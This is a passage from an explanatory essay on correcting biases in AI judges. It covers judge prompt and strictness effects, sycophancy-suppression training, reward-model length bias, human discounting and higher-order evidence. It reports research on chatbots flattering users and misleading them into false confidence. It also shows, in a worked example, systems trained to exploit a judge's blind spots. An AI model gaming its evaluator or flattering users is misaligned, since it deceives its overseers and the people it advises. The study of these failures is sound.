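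A correction can fix a shift that affects all scores alike, but it can't recover a ranking when the judge gives most proposals the same score. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals it judged, although it still wrote a specific critique of each. After the switch from version 3.1 to 3.2, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on proposals of known quality before relying on it.

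### Asking a judge to be stricter

Changing a judge's prompt can change the direction of its errors without much affecting its accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check a chatbot's answers to 600 difficult questions against the official answers. Wrong approvals made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a detailed one. An evaluator who measured the bias with the minimal prompt and used that measurement to correct results from the detailed one would probably overcorrect.

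The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this figure may be too high. Most of the reference labels came from near-unanimous agreement among the judges themselves, so a mistake that almost all of them made would count as correct.

Judges differ greatly in how they respond to being told to be strict or lenient. In *SLMJury*, telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy by 11.9% when it could reason at length, because it reasoned itself into rejecting correct answers. The same instruction had almost no effect when the model had to answer in a few words. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy by 10.2%, because it began to approve wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The best judges barely changed under any persona.

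Safety judges respond much more strongly to explicit rules. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. At least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Even the tone of a prompt can affect strictness. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) found that politeness had a large effect on one of eight judges and mostly small effects on the others.

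Another way to make a judge stricter is to approve an answer only if the judge's stated probability that it is right exceeds a high threshold. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested this on judges that approved 18–55% of wrong answers at the default threshold. To bring approvals down to 35% of all answers, the researchers had to set the threshold somewhere between 0.97 and 0.998, depending on whether the judge was a Gemma, Mistral or Qwen model. Most of the answers rejected at that level were ones the judge had rated as probably right.

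Warning a judge that the work may be poor can also make it reject good work. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges decided whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and the researchers added a remark that contradicted the judge's original verdict. On a set of command-line tasks, a remark that the agent had done badly overturned 28% of correct approvals, while praise overturned only 5% of correct rejections. Negative remarks overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than praise did on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, where most of the work had passed, praise overturned 36% of correct rejections, and negative remarks overturned 21% of correct approvals.

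The size of a bias can also depend on details unrelated to strictness. In the bet experiment by Ben Natan and Tsur, Gemini wrongly ruled for the user 12.5% of the time when the user's claim came first and 23.9% of the time when it came last. A correction estimated from one order would be badly wrong for the other.

### Training a bias away

Training a model not to give in to users can make it ignore good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep their correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset. But it also corrected its wrong answers less often when given real evidence, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 48.9 points when the user presented it.

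The same training made Qwen3-8B, which had initially given in less than the other models, give in more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The training doesn't have to make a model less open to evidence. On a dataset of questions about less well-known people and things, it made Llama 3.1 both firmer under pressure and more responsive to evidence. Training Llama 3.1 on both skills together also avoided the loss of openness on the fact-checking dataset.

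An earlier experiment in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar overcorrection. Users tentatively suggested the right answer to models that had given a wrong one. Three 7B models fine-tuned against flattery accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models that were only told to think step by step accepted 60.9% to 75.2%, but wrong suggestions also misled them much more easily.

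*SWAY* (2026) reports that explicitly telling models not to be sycophantic sometimes made them more sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) recommends checking whether a model still changes its answer when it should. Without that check, a judge that ignores every objection would look free of sycophancy.

Removing a bias can also reveal that a judge relied on little else. *One Bias After Another* removed the effect of length from its five reward models. When the correct solution to a maths problem was the verbose one, four became more accurate, with one rising from 56% to 76%. The fifth, DeBERTa, fell from 84% to 47%, and it was no better when the correct solution was concise. Random guessing would score 50%, so DeBERTa's earlier success probably came from preferring long answers.

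A correction can also become wrong when the judged system changes, especially if its developer trains it to earn the judge's approval. Suppose a chatbot gives 600 good answers and 400 bad ones. The judge approves all the good answers and rejects 60% of the bad ones, so the chatbot's raw score is 76%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly adjusts to 60%. Training then fixes 200 of the 240 bad answers the judge caught and none of the 160 it missed. Now 80% of the chatbot's answers are good, but its raw score is 96%, which the old correction adjusts to only 93%. The judge hasn't changed, but its specificity has fallen from 60% to 20% because it catches only 40 of the 200 remaining bad answers.

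*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias from a reward model can redirect training towards the biases that remain. For example, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for long answers may learn to flatter users instead.

### How people discount

People often discount too little even when they know about a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, the estimators learned that their adviser profited from high estimates.

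This disclosure left the estimators worse off. They discounted the advice more, but the advisers also raised their suggestions by about $4 on average, which more than offset the extra discount. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to counter the expected discount and felt freer to do so once they had given fair warning. An AI judge with fixed error rates won't react like this, but people who read its scores may still discount too little, as the estimators did.

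People can also discount too much. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Wegener and Petty (1995) argued that people correct for a bias according to their own theory of its direction and size. If the theory is wrong, the correction creates a bias that wasn't there before.

People who correct for a bias they don't have can create the opposite bias, as Petty, Wegener and White found in a 1998 study of persuasion. When people gave a message little thought, they found it more convincing if it came from someone likeable. Asking them not to let their feelings about the source affect them removed the difference. When people thought carefully about the message, the source made no difference until they were given the same request, which made the dislikeable source more persuasive. Statistical methods can fail in the same way. For example, the length correction worsened the results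 of a simulated judge that had no length bias.

Flattering AI advice is hard to discount because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants read AI advice about an invented conflict or discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. Flattering advice made them surer that they were right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale for the invented conflicts and 1 point for the real ones. They also rated it about 9% higher in quality than franker advice, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

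These experiments compared two kinds of advice and didn't test whether a warning would help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies, which found that some people who notice the flattery become more sceptical, while others see nothing wrong with it.

### Discounting only unwelcome evidence

People who know about biases can use them as an excuse to dismiss whatever they dislike, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). Someone who has learned about overconfidence or motivated reasoning can always find some bias in an opponent's argument. If they don't examine their own arguments as closely, the knowledge moves them further from the truth.

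Discounting verdicts for bias only when they are unwelcome skews the results, even though each objection may be valid. Suppose 100 equally reliable verdicts on a chatbot are evenly split, and its developer rejects half of the unfavourable ones because the judge is known to be biased. Of the 75 that remain, 67% are favourable. Applying a length correction only when a rival with longer answers is ahead skews the results in the same way. Choosing the correction before seeing the results prevents this.

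### True reports that mislead

A source can mislead by choosing which true facts to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips it ten times and reports truthfully that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

The right inference from the three heads depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If they decided in advance to report those three whatever the result, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds are 8 to 1. If they reported every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. Similarly, if a developer runs ten AI judges and publishes the three most favourable scores, readers need to know that selection rule to interpret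 the scores.

Knowing that a source selects its facts doesn't fully protect the listener. Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations about a yes-or-no question between a user and a chatbot that sometimes flattered the user. In each round, the user gave an opinion and the chatbot received two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. The chatbot then either reported one of the facts at random or gave whatever response would best support the user's opinion, true or not. They counted how often the user became 99% confident of the wrong answer within 100 rounds.

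A user who assumed the chatbot was honest was misled half the time if it always flattered. An ideal reasoner who knew how the flattery worked, but not how often it happened, was misled much less often. When 10–50% of responses were flattering, though, this user was still misled more often than with an honest chatbot. At higher rates, the user could recognise the pattern and stop trusting the chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts didn't solve the problem. A chatbot that selected true facts misled the informed user more easily than one that made facts up, perhaps because selection is harder to detect.

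Bayes' rule limits the damage if the user's model of the chatbot is correct. The chance of reaching 99% confidence in the wrong answer is then at most about 1%, averaged over the rates of flattery that the user considers possible. This limit doesn't apply to the reader in Liang's exercise, because that reader has ruled out the true size of the bias.

### Should we adjust a judgement to its expected reliability?

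Philosophers disagree about how to discount when the unreliable source is one's own reasoning. In an example from Adam Elga, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then learns that she is probably short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Her fuel gauge and map are first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether she can reach the airport. The information about her oxygen is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well she can assess the first-order evidence.

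Suppose pilots in her condition get such calculations right 60% of the time. Calibrationists hold that she should be 60% confident in her answer, however convincing it seems. Their best argument is that pilots who simply trust their calculations have no safeguard against error. About 40 out of 100 would be wrong, and they couldn't rely on repeating the calculation because the same impairment would affect the check. David Christensen argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that someone in this position must to some extent set aside the reasoning in doubt, even if it happens to be correct.

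The best argument against calibrationism is that it ignores the evidence that matters most. Suppose two pilots in the same condition both conclude that they have enough fuel, but only one has calculated correctly. Under calibrationism, both should be 60% confident, although only one pilot's evidence supports the conclusion. Thomas Kelly has raised this kind of objection in the related debate about disagreement between equally reliable people. He argues that what it is rational to believe depends partly on what the original evidence supports.

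Adding one's own judgement to the first-order evidence counts that evidence twice. Suppose the evidence favours a claim by 9 to 1, and a reasoner who is right 80% of the time accepts the claim after studying the evidence. Calibrating to the reasoner's reliability gives odds of 4 to 1 and ignores the original 9 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 36 to 1, but the judgement was already based on the evidence. Someone who knew for certain what the evidence supported would stay at 9 to 1. Calibrationists reply that the reasoner can't be certain what the evidence supports.

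Sliwa and Horowitz (2015) propose a compromise in *Respecting All the Evidence*: a person's confidence in the answer that the evidence actually supports should match their expected reliability, even if they reached a different answer. The pilot who calculated correctly should then be 60% confident that she has enough fuel, and the one who made the error should be 40% confident. This gives the first-order evidence a role again. But the second pilot can't follow the advice unless she finds the error that her condition makes her likely to miss.

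Miriam Schoenfield (2018) suggests in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* that the two sides are answering different questions. Following the first-order evidence is the plan that would make people most accurate if they carried it out perfectly, but calibrating is the plan they should adopt when they might carry it out badly.

An evaluator who sees only an AI judge's verdicts has no evidence from the answers themselves to discard, so calibrating to the judge's measured reliability is the natural choice. An evaluator who has also read the answers risks counting the same evidence twice. If a confident tone raised both the evaluator's and the judge's ratings, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The evaluator can estimate how much weaker by using a labelled sample to measure how often answers that both approve are good.
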